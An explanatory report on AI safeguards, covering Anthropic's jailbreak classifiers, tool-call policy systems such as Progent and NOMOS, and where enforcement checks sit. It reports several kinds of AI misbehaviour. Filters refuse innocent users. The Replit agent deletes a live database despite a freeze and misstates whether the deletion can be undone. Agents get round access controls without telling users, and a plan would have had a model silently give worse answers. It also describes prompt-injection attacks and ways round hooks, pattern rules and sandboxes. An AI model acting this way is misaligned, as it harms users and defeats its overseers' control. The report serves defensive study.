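Attackers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions despite the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the two later systems. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

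However, a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A contest can therefore end without a winner even when better-equipped people would find successful attacks. Tests of other filters against adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence, support the same conclusion.

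During development, Anthropic found that bugs in the software around its classifiers could work as jailbreaks, so it recommends testing the whole system end to end.

### How many requests do the filters refuse?

Even a low refusal rate produces many refusals when a system handles a very large number of exchanges. Anthropic's 2025 system reportedly refused 0.38% of exchanges, or 3,800 per million. At 0.05%, the final system would refuse 500 per million, 87% fewer.

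That comparison probably overstates the improvement. The 0.38% figure represents 19 extra refusals in a sample of only 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own version of the older design, which refused far fewer requests.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
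| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 360 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 500 |

By these figures, the final system refuses about a third fewer requests than the older design, but slightly more than the two versions in between. Its clearest advantage is that it needs less computing. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

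Some of the refused exchanges are real attacks, but probably not many. Suppose 20 exchanges in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the system catches them all. The other 480 refusals, or 96% of the total, would still affect people who had done nothing wrong. When attacks are this rare, even a very accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people.

### What Anthropic runs now

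Anthropic began using the newer system in the first half of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In June, it released Claude Fable 5 with an expanded set of classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), these classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

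When one of these classifiers flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice. A false alarm does less harm this way because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger easily. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover far more subjects. Some false alarms were absurd. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch in launch week.

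Anthropic originally planned for Fable to give a worse answer, without telling the user, if a prompt seemed aimed at developing a competing advanced language model. Researchers objected that nobody could then trust the model's results, and a day after the launch Anthropic agreed to switch models openly in these cases too.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a minor jailbreak may get an attacker into this band without reaching anything dangerous. The company classified a bypass reported by Amazon researchers as this kind of jailbreak, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. The US government still imposed export controls in response to the report, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. It then trained a new classifier that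 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, but later reduced the number of false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still blocked as of August.

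The current version, Fable 5.2, came out in November. It still has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for all users, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations with an approved need for fewer restrictions can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

### Rules that companies add to their own traffic

A company that uses another company's model often wants its own rules. For example, Anthropic's classifiers look for help with weapons and cyberattacks, so they probably wouldn't stop an employee from pasting a customer's bank details into a prompt.

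One way to add such rules is to send all AI traffic through a gateway. Databricks' *AI governance guide* describes one that handles models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as coding agents and tools that use MCP. Ordinary permissions determine who may call each model or tool. A second set of rules then checks the content of each call. Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables* describes these rules, which are still in beta testing.

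A service policy can run before the call, after the reply, or both. It allows or denies the interaction, and for a tool call it can also require a person's approval. A company can use Databricks' ready-made policies, write its own as a short program, describe a rule in plain English for a model to apply, or send the content to an outside security vendor for a decision.

When the mail assistant from earlier summarises a budget document for Priya, the company could mask any bank account numbers before the document goes to the outside model. A custom policy receives the sender's identity along with the text, so the company could also write one that denies prompts containing the codename "Kestrel" unless the sender works on that project.

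If a policy breaks or takes too long to run, the gateway denies the request, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. Administrators can first run a policy in a mode that only records what it would have done, so they can count false alarms before the policy affects employees.

The documentation also reveals some gaps:

- When a model judges a reply, it receives only the reply, without the prompt. This is the arrangement that Anthropic abandoned because attackers could disguise the output.
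- Policies with the same priority can all run even after one of them has denied the request. A rule meant to keep confidential text inside the company may therefore deny a prompt while another policy sends the same prompt to an outside vendor. Administrators can avoid this by giving the denying rule an earlier place in the order.
- If a reply appears on screen as the model writes it, the user may see sensitive data before the filter recognises it. Databricks offers a setting that holds back the whole reply until the check has finished, at the price of a delay.
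- The gateway can forward some requests to a model provider unchanged, and Databricks does not apply service policies to those.

Company rules differ from a laboratory's safeguards mainly because the company and the laboratory know and control different things. The company knows its employees, projects and confidential data, and its administrators can change a rule in an afternoon. It usually can't run a probe on a hosted model, because the provider doesn't share the model's activations. The laboratory can access the activations and can afford to train special classifiers and pay people to attack them, but it applies broadly the same rules to thousands of customers whose business it knows little about.

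The two sets of rules are also independent. If a security firm gets permission from Anthropic to ask about software exploits, its own gateway may still block those questions until an administrator changes the policy.

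## How are rules for an agent's tool calls written?

A content filter has to estimate what a text means, whereas a rule on a tool call can usually check the call's typed arguments directly. When the mail assistant tries to send Priya her summary, the software around the model receives something like this:

```
send_email(recipient   = "priya@firm.example",
           subject     = "Budget summary",
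           body        = "Spending rose by 4% ...",
           attachments = [])
```

In a tool call that sends an email, the recipient is a string in a known field, and the attachments are a list with a length. A short program can check both against a rule and will reach the same decision every time, however persuasive the text that led the model to propose the call.

Exact rules best suit arguments with a predictable form, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. The body of an email is free text, so a rule on it has the same weaknesses as a word list. Rules are even harder to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking, because the arguments of a click are a position on the screen, and the same position may hold "Cancel" in one window and "Delete" in another. Progent, the tool-call control by Shi and colleagues, does not yet cover such agents.

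### Allow, forbid and the default

A rule in Progent has a tool name, an effect (allow or forbid), conditions on the arguments, a priority number, and a fallback for calls that it blocks. The conditions can compare numbers, look a value up in a list, measure the length of a list, or match text against a pattern. In simplified notation, a firm might give its mail assistant these three rules:

```
1  forbid send_email when attachments.length > 0            priority 2
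2  allow  send_email when recipient matches *@firm.example  priority 1
3  allow  read_file  when path matches /budget/*            priority 1
```

For each call, Progent sorts the rules for that tool by priority, with forbid rules ahead of allow rules when priorities are equal. It then applies the first rule whose conditions the call meets. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

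Under these rules, the assistant can send Priya the summary, because rule 1 does not match and rule 2 does. If the assistant attaches the budget file, rule 1 blocks the message. The default blocks sending messages to outside addresses and deleting mail, because no rule matches either action.

If the author swapped the priorities of rules 1 and 2, Priya could receive the attachment, because the allow rule would match first. Progent therefore warns the author when it finds two rules that the same call could match, but it cannot tell which one the author meant to take precedence. It also catches type errors, such as a condition on the length of a number.

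After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user what to do, or send the agent a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying something else. It normally sends the message, so an agent that has tried to follow a planted instruction can still finish the user's task.

Some systems let a call through unless a rule blocks it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes one with two kinds of rule. A prohibition blocks a call while a condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until a condition holds. The two behave differently when information is missing. If an airline's agent doesn't know what type of ticket a customer has, a prohibition on changing basic-economy tickets would let the change through, while a precondition that the customer confirm the change would block it until the confirmation arrived.

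### Rules written by hand

Text that the agent reads later can't influence a person who writes the rules in advance. Hand-written rules have also produced the best security results. According to Yu and colleagues, the second version of Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo to 0% with hand-written rules. Shi and colleagues reached 0% with hand-written rules on ASB (Agent Security Bench), a benchmark in which the attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolset. However, whoever wrote the ASB rules knew which tools to trust, and people writing rules in practice may not.

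The main drawback of writing rules by hand is the work and foresight required. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that recommends trips. A rule that restricted its inputs to approved values would have to list every possible destination and landmark. An email rule can replace such a list with a pattern, such as "any address at the firm's domain", but there is no such pattern for place names. Rules for individual tasks are even less practical to write by hand, because every request needs different ones.

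People also make mistakes when they write rules. Yu and colleagues wrote rules from the policy documents of a simulated airline and a simulated shop to measure how often agents broke the policies. A later audit found that their shop rules missed refunds to a card the customer had not paid with, and exchanges of an item for itself. One of their airline rules also prohibited cabin upgrades that the policy allowed.

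In Progent, a person can write a few generic rules that apply to every task, such as a list of approved recipients for bank transfers, and a language model can write the rules for the task at hand. The model may revise its own rules during the task, but not the generic ones.

### Rules derived from the user's request

At the start of a task, Progent gives a model the user's request and the list of available tools. The model writes rules that allow only the tools the task needs and limit their arguments. It has not yet read any outside data, so instructions planted in that data cannot have affected the rules.

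The earlier request to carry out Alice's to-do list needs updates along the way. With illustrative tool names, the policy would develop like this:

| Event | Proposed change | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request. | The model writes the first policy. | Allow `search_email` when the sender is Alice |
| The agent reads Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack. | Add permission to read recent mail and post to the team's Slack channel. The user approves. | Allow `search_email` when the sender is Alice; allow `read_recent_email`; allow `post_slack` when the channel is "team" |
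| The agent reads the recent mail, in which an outsider has planted an instruction to forward the whole inbox. | If the planted text fools the model, add permission to forward mail to the outsider. The user declines. | The same three rules |
| The agent tries to forward the inbox. | None | The same three rules; Progent blocks the call because no rule allows `forward_email` |
| The agent posts the summary. | None | The same three rules; Progent lets the call through |

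Even if the agent in this example is completely fooled, it can't forward the inbox, because the policy exists outside the agent and the agent's text cannot change it.

Updating the policy is risky because Alice's list and the planted instruction both reach the agent in emails. Progent first prompts a model to decide whether the latest tool call could have returned information that requires a new policy. This prompt includes the call but not its result, so an instruction planted in the result cannot affect the answer. If the answer is yes, Progent gives the model the result in a second prompt and asks for a revised policy. The model then has to read the outsider's text, and it could write a rule that the outsider wants.

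### Narrowing and expansion

The current version of Progent therefore compares each revised policy with the old one before using it. The comparison relies on an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. In effect, the solver looks for a tool call *c* that the new policy allows and the old one does not:

∃c : new(c) ∧ ¬old(c)

If an update permits no new calls, it is a *narrowing*, and Progent applies it automatically. For example, it might replace permission to post in any Slack channel with permission to post only in "team". If an update permits any new call, it is an *expansion* and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee "monotonic confinement", meaning that the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion.

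A single update can both remove and add permissions. After the agent has found Alice's email, for example, the model might remove the permission to search for it and add the permission to read recent mail. Because the new policy allows at least one call that the old policy blocked, the update has to count as an expansion, or the guarantee would fail. If Progent is set to refuse all expansions, it refuses the whole update, so the agent presumably keeps the search permission it no longer needs. A person reviewing the update can instead delete the unwanted rule and keep the rest.

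The solver checks only whether an update expands the set of permitted calls. An update that lets the agent do what Alice asked and one that would let it forward the inbox both expand it, so something other than the solver has to distinguish them.

### How well Progent works

Shi and colleagues tested four ways of handling approval on AgentDojo.

| Setting | First policy | Narrowing | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
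| Updates off | Accepted automatically | Never happens | Never happens |
| Auto-deny | Accepted automatically | Applied | Refused |
| Auto-approve | Accepted automatically | Applied | Applied |
| Manual approval | Reviewed by a person | Applied | Decided by a person |

Progent's best-known results come from auto-approve, a setting chosen as the worst case because it simulates a user who agrees to everything. In this setting, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one.

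The solver did not contribute to these figures, because auto-approve accepts every update the solver flags. Yu and colleagues note that Progent's second version, which did not yet sort updates with a solver, had already reported 1.0% on AgentDojo. The protection came from the policy model, which mostly wrote tight rules and mostly ignored planted instructions when revising them.

Auto-deny was the most secure of the three automatic settings. Auto-approve had a slightly higher attack success rate, but was more secure and more useful than switching updates off. Manual approval reduced the attack success rate to 0%, assuming a security-conscious reviewer who would never, for example, approve bank transfers without a limit on the recipient.

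Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would rarely have to decide anything. That share probably depends on the benchmark, though. Many AgentDojo requests make clear from the start what the agent will need to do, whereas a request like the one about Alice's list needs an expansion before the agent can do any useful work.

Shi and colleagues also left two of AgentDojo's attacks out of every test. Both try to make the agent book a legitimate hotel other than the one the user would have wanted. A rule on tool calls can't stop this kind of attack, because the attacker's booking uses a tool that the task needs, with arguments that look normal.

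In the original tests on AgentDojo, Progent's model-written policies reduced the share of tasks the agent completed only slightly, from 79.4% to 76.3%. Other researchers have since run Progent with newer models and found larger drops. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, tested it on AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. The table's task completion rates are from runs without an attack.

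| Test | Agent's model | Tasks completed, without → with Progent | Attack success, without → with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 79.4% → 76.3% | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking only (Yu and colleagues) | Gemma 4 26B | 79.2% → 62.5% | 46.5% → 5.6% |
| AgentDojo (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% → 81.6% | 6.1% → 0.8% |
| AgentDojo (Zhang and colleagues) | MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% → 51.0% | 3.1% → 0.2% |
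| AgentDyn (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% → 21.7% | 8.6% → 1.4% |
| AgentDyn (Zhang and colleagues) | MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% → 20.0% | 3.6% → 2.9% |

Progent still blocks most attacks in nearly all these tests, but it reduces the share of useful work completed by 3 to 55 percentage points. The loss depends partly on the model. It is by far the largest on AgentDyn, where an agent often learns what to do, and to whom, from outside text. A policy written from the user's request will not include those actions, so the agent can take them only if an update to the policy allows them.

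The newer models also resisted most of the attacks without an added defense. For MiniMax-M2.5 on AgentDojo, Progent prevented about 3 successful attacks per 100 attempts, but the agent completed about 35 fewer tasks per 100. That security gain seems too small to justify the lost tasks, although tests with fixed attack texts understate what a persistent attacker can do.

In the banking tests, 16 attacks succeeded against Progent. Twelve involved just two user requests, to pay a bill the same way as last month and to pay a bill stored in a file. The other four involved refunds. None of these requests includes the account that should receive the money, so a policy based on the request allows payment to any account, including one the attacker supplies.

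### Can a hostile email loosen the policy?

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, criticise Progent's policy updates. They acknowledge that an attacker has to get past two prompts, but argue that the defence still depends on a model to separate legitimate content from malicious instructions in the tool's results. If the model fails, the update may relax the policy. They recommend having a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate updates.

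This criticism fits the earlier versions of Progent. Villa and colleagues describe the two prompts but not the solver check, which Yu and colleagues say was added in the third version. With the check, a model fooled by planted text can propose a looser policy but can't put it into effect. Auto-deny rejects every looser policy. Under manual approval, a person has to agree to the change, so the outcome depends on how carefully that person reads the request. The solver is arguably a better answer to the criticism than a second model, because planted text cannot influence it.

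However, the criticism still applies in full under auto-approve, the setting used for the best-known results. Shi and colleagues tested this setting with three kinds of attack aimed at the update process, and attack success rose only slightly. This is evidence that the model was hard to fool with those attacks, but it is not a guarantee.

The solver check leaves two other problems. First, planted text might lead the model to remove a permission that the task needs. Progent would apply this change automatically because it narrows the policy, and the agent would get stuck, though the attacker would steal nothing. Second, the policy may be too loose from the start, as in the bill-payment cases, where the attacker doesn't need an update.

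### Rules learned from past runs

AgentGuardian records an agent's behaviour during a trial period, which Abaev and colleagues call the staging phase, and then allows only similar behaviour. This avoids both hand-written rules and rules based on a single request.

After the trial, AgentGuardian groups similar tool calls and derives a rule from each group. For numbers, such as the length of the input or the time of day, the rule allows the range seen in the group. For text, such as a file path, the software finds shared beginnings and endings and turns them into patterns, which a language model merges into a shorter list. AgentGuardian also records the order in which the agent used its tools and blocks sequences that never occurred in the trial.

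The published example is a policy for a research agent's file-reading tool. It allows the tool to run between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in the logs. As printed, the policy's path pattern has three alternatives, and the third matches any path that has no spaces and ends in ".txt". The agent could therefore read `./Payroll/salaries.txt`, although Abaev and colleagues write that the pattern limits it to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI", with further limits on the names of the "AI" files.

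Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each, they used 60 harmless runs to learn the rules and tested them on 40 more harmless runs and 10 that should have violated the policy. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 violations and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 harmless runs. In another 6 harmless runs, the agent's model made an error, such as inventing a file name, and AgentGuardian flagged all of them.

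With only 20 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. Some of the violations were easy to catch. The published samples for the research assistant include email addresses with two @ signs or none, which an ordinary web form would reject. The IT support samples are more realistic and combine a routine complaint with a command that the agent should not run. Both misses were in the IT support tests.

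Rules learned from past runs can go wrong in several ways:

- The trial may be too short. With only 10 runs, the patterns for one tool were so general that they matched any text. With 60 runs they became much stricter.
- The trial may leave out rare but legitimate work. Half of the wrongly rejected runs had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half used a sequence of steps that had not come up before. An employee who worked until nine in the evening would also find the file-reading tool blocked.
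- Somebody may misuse the agent during the trial, and the misuse then becomes part of the policy. Abaev and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and suggest excluding rare inputs or having IT staff review them.

A learned rule describes what people have done, which may differ from what the organisation wants to allow. If employees routinely sent customer data to their private addresses during the trial, AgentGuardian would learn to permit it.

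### Rules compiled from company documents

Many organisations already have written policies, such as "basic economy flights cannot be modified". Developers often paste the whole document into an agent's prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Yu and colleagues tested this approach on τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service under a written company policy. They counted only calls that changed something, such as a booking or an order. For an agent based on a small open-weight model, 66.3% of these calls broke the policy in the airline simulation and 30.8% did in the shop simulation.

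NOMOS turns such a document into rules that a program can enforce. A language model reads each clause, chooses a condition such as "the ticket is basic economy" from a fixed list prepared by a person, and chooses which tools the rule should apply to. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that win a majority vote. The program then applies the rules without a model, and each decision takes a few microseconds.

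The model's first drafts contained many rules that could not work. One clause in the shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools needed for authentication, so no customer could ever have been authenticated. Another draft rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status, and others depended on arguments that the tool didn't have.

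NOMOS checks for these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the shop (13%). After it had also merged duplicates and removed rules that lost the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. Yu and colleagues also ran the compiler without the checks on a separate set of drafts, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules it produced could never work. A much larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model alone would not solve the problem.

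A rule can also run as written and pass every structural check but still misstate the policy. For example, a telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

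With the finished rules in place, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The drop is smaller if one reads the policy as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes announced together. On that reading, violations fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed somewhat more of its tasks, because an improper change usually meant failing the task. The shop agent completed about as many tasks as before.

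About half of the shop's remaining violations broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one on refunds to the wrong card and one on exchanging an item for itself. The researchers had missed the same two clauses when they wrote rules by hand. The compiled airline rules also wrongly refused the same cabin upgrades as the hand-written ones.

AgentDojo has no company policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four environments and compiled those.

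| Environment | Attack success, without → with NOMOS | Tasks completed, without → with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office suite | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The compiled banking rules stopped the attacks that had got past Progent. They allow payments only to people whom the user has named or paid before, however the user phrases the request. But they also block a legitimate payment when the account number appears only in the bill. And in 8 of 288 attacked runs, a planted instruction caused the agent to send money to somebody the user had paid before. AgentDojo doesn't count these as successful attacks, though the user still lost the money.

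On Slack, the rules made the agent almost useless. They let the agent act only on a channel, person or web address that the user has named, but many Slack tasks require the agent to find these by reading messages. A more precise rule would have to depend on where each piece of data came from and whether that source was trustworthy.

In the travel results, one compiled rule was weaker than the policy clause it came from. The clause required the user to have requested a calendar event's title and participants, but the rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, which satisfied the rule and let a planted instruction create a calendar event. When Yu and colleagues compiled the same policy again, they got a stricter rule that would have blocked the event. An organisation that compiles its policy once could get either version,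 so somebody should compare the rules with the original text. This is feasible because each environment has three or four rules, and each rule includes the sentence it came from.

### Drafted by a model, checked by people, then frozen

ActGov combines several of these methods. A model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of normal tasks, and attacks that succeeded against earlier drafts. A solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would violate a security requirement that people wrote in advance. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final rules before deployment, and the rules don't change after that, so an email the agent reads later cannot loosen them.

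The solver's proofs apply only to a simplified record of each tool call. A model fills in some of the record's entries while the agent runs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets an entry wrong, a correct rule can still lead to the wrong decision.

Zhang and colleagues report that an agent running DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 60.0% of its AgentDyn tasks under ActGov, compared with 21.7% under Progent and 76.7% with no defence. Attack success under ActGov was 0.7%. ActGov had an advantage because it had learned from half of the benchmark's attack cases before being tested on the other half. In a version without human review, three models each drafted a set of rules. All three sets kept attack success at or below 0.7%, but task completion ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, so using a weaker drafting model mainly made the rules too strict.

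The rules did not transfer well to new tasks. The same agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules drafted for AgentDojo, and 22.4% of AgentDojo's tasks with rules drafted for AgentDyn. No attack succeeded in either case, because the rules blocked most tool calls they did not cover. An organisation that connects its agent to a new set of tools would probably have to draft and review the rules again.

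## Where must the check sit to be enforced?

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

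The freeze was only an instruction to the model. The agent could still send a delete command to the live database, and nothing outside the model blocked it. Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

### Precise and vague rules, hard and soft enforcement

Baracaldo sorts rules like this one by how precise their definitions are and how firmly a mechanism enforces them. Hard enforcement is deterministic, so the same request always gets the same decision. Soft enforcement relies on a model, which may make the wrong decision.

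| | Hard enforcement | Soft enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise rule** | A separate program checks every database request against formal access rules | A prompt tells the agent not to change the database |
| **Vague rule** | No complete method exists; the nearest splits an instruction into small steps, then checks each one and repeats it if necessary | A trained classifier looks for hateful speech |

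Soft enforcement is often the best choice for a vague rule. Flattery, for example, has no precise test, so a developer who wants less of it has to use imperfect methods, such as adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs. Baracaldo objects to soft enforcement of a rule that a program could have enforced exactly. She calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and attributes the Replit deletion to it. It is popular because anyone can write any rule into a prompt in a minute.

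An agent can break such a rule without an attacker. Baracaldo cites *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), in which Jha, Triedman and colleagues simulated ordinary errors, such as a missing file. In 64.7% of the runs where the agent encountered an error, it then did something dangerous, such as getting around an access control. In more than half of these cases, it never told the user.

Written instructions can't keep the database safe, but they are still useful as guidance because an agent that has read the rules can take them into account when it plans.

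### A written allowlist compared with a hidden tool

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well models follow a written list of permitted tools. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub and grouped by area, such as payments or analytics. Each agent was assigned to one area, and each of the 200 tasks tried to get an agent to use a tool from outside its area. Some tasks asked for the forbidden operation outright, some only implied it, and others claimed special authority or began with a harmless request.

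Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received between 71 and 182 tools from both areas, with no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tool registry) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

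| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist (95% interval) | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8% to 7.7%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4% to 16.9%) | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5% to 43.9%) | 0% |

The allowlist worked well for Llama but barely helped Qwen, although the two models are about the same size. Of the four approaches, claims of special authority worked best against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and 22% with the allowlist.

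The zeros in the last column result from the design, because a model that must choose from a list can't choose something that isn't on it. They also don't measure misuse of permitted tools. An agent that handles payments needs the refund tool, and hiding the analytics tools won't stop it from refunding the wrong customer.

The other figures probably overstate how often these models would break the rule in normal use, because Uppala's setup forced the model to pick a tool every time. It could not decline requests outside its job, which would have been the sensible response. The choice of models also limits the result, since two are small open-weight models from 2024, the third is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and none is close to the leading models of late 2026.

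In a follow-up, Uppala let the models decline and included 100 requests that the agent could not fulfil with its permitted tools. The right response to these was to call no tool. Haiku did this 99% of the time, whether the forbidden tools were hidden or only forbidden in the prompt. Qwen did it 35% of the time when the tools were forbidden in the prompt and 86% when they were hidden. For Llama, the figures were 13% and 29%, so even with the forbidden tools hidden, it usually tried to call something that could not do the job.

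Haiku's 99% suggests that being forced to choose caused many of its violations in the main experiment. But with the written allowlist, Haiku completed only 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests correctly, so it may have been reluctant to call tools. The follow-up used different requests from the main experiment, so it can't settle the question.

Microsoft ran a smaller internal test of rules that exist only in the prompt, with 45 adversarial requests and 15 valid ones. It reported violations on 26.67% of the adversarial requests. The rate depends on the model and the requests, but neither test showed that a prompt alone was enough.

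### Six places to put a check

Hiding tools is one of several options. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes four places to enforce rules on an agent's actions: a gateway for the tool protocol, code added to the agent's software, the core of the operating system, and an integration with the agent's vendor. Checks can also sit in the browser or in the service that receives the request. The position of a check affects what information it has and how it can be bypassed.

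| Where the check is | What it can check | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The agent's role and each tool's name | Misuse of a listed tool, or a call to a hidden tool that still works |
| Hook before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | Tools the hook does not cover, and whatever a command does once it is running |
| Gateway | Calls to tool servers, and their replies | Calls that take another route |
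| Browser traffic | Requests from the browser to websites | Actions outside the browser |
| Operating-system sandbox | The files and network addresses a program tries to reach | A harmful request to a permitted address |
| Receiving service | The credential, the operation and the resource | A harmful request with a valid credential |

The tool list is the earliest of the six places where the check can sit. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of its software development platform, an administrator can set a tool to "Always Deny" so that the agent never receives it. If the service that looks up these rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults.

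A hidden tool may still work if the agent calls it by name. The model could invent the name or find it in a planted instruction. Uppala's proxy therefore checks permission again when the call arrives.

### Hooks and the commands they miss

A hook is a small program that the agent's software runs before it carries out a tool call. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a hook that compares each call with a signed record of the agent's permissions and spending limits. If the checking service is unavailable, the call fails. The check works only if the agent's software runs the hook every time, and an incomplete configuration can easily prevent that.

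In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes wanting an agent to edit a program's source code and tests but not its configuration. He attached a hook to the tool `write_file`. The agent made both edits he had asked for but used another tool, `apply_diff`, so neither went through the hook. Nothing harmful happened, and Eisele noticed that the hook had been bypassed only because he read the log of tool calls.

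He then extended the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit that his rule allowed. The hook looked for the file's path in a field called `input`, as the documentation described, but did not find that field in the data it received. After fixing this, he still had to deal with links inside a permitted folder that lead to a file outside it. The final version did not check shell commands.

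That last gap is large because the shell tool can run almost any command on a computer, and many commands can change a file. The tool's main argument is free text, which exact rules handle poorly. Anthropic lets users of its coding agent, Claude Code, block commands that match a pattern. But it warns that a rule against `git push`, which publishes code, misses the same command written with an extra option. It says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

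Even a rule that matches every spelling of a command applies only to the command itself. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, Claude Code's permission rules do not constrain what a shell command does once it is running. If a rule lets an agent run a project's tests, for example, the agent may have written those tests itself. Because tests are programs, permission to run them is then close to permission to run any code.

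### Sandboxes and browser traffic

An operating-system sandbox limits what a running program can reach, regardless of the wording of the command that started it. By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code's shell lets commands, and any programs they start, change files only in the working folder and its subfolders. Network traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox.

The sandbox's default for reading is much looser, letting commands read nearly every file on the computer. Claude Code's built-in file tools follow separate rules. The University of Vermont warns users that these tools and the shell reach the same files, but that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

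A sandbox also doesn't check the purpose of a request. Uchibeke notes that sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients. If the mail assistant has to reach the firm's mail server, a sandbox can permit that connection and block others. But it can't let the assistant send the budget summary to Priya while blocking the same email to a stranger, because both messages go to the same server.

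When an agent clicks through websites, checking the browser's traffic can reveal more about its actions than checking its tool calls. The tool calls contain only screen positions, but a click that buys something or sends a message normally makes the browser send the website a request, which a program can inspect.

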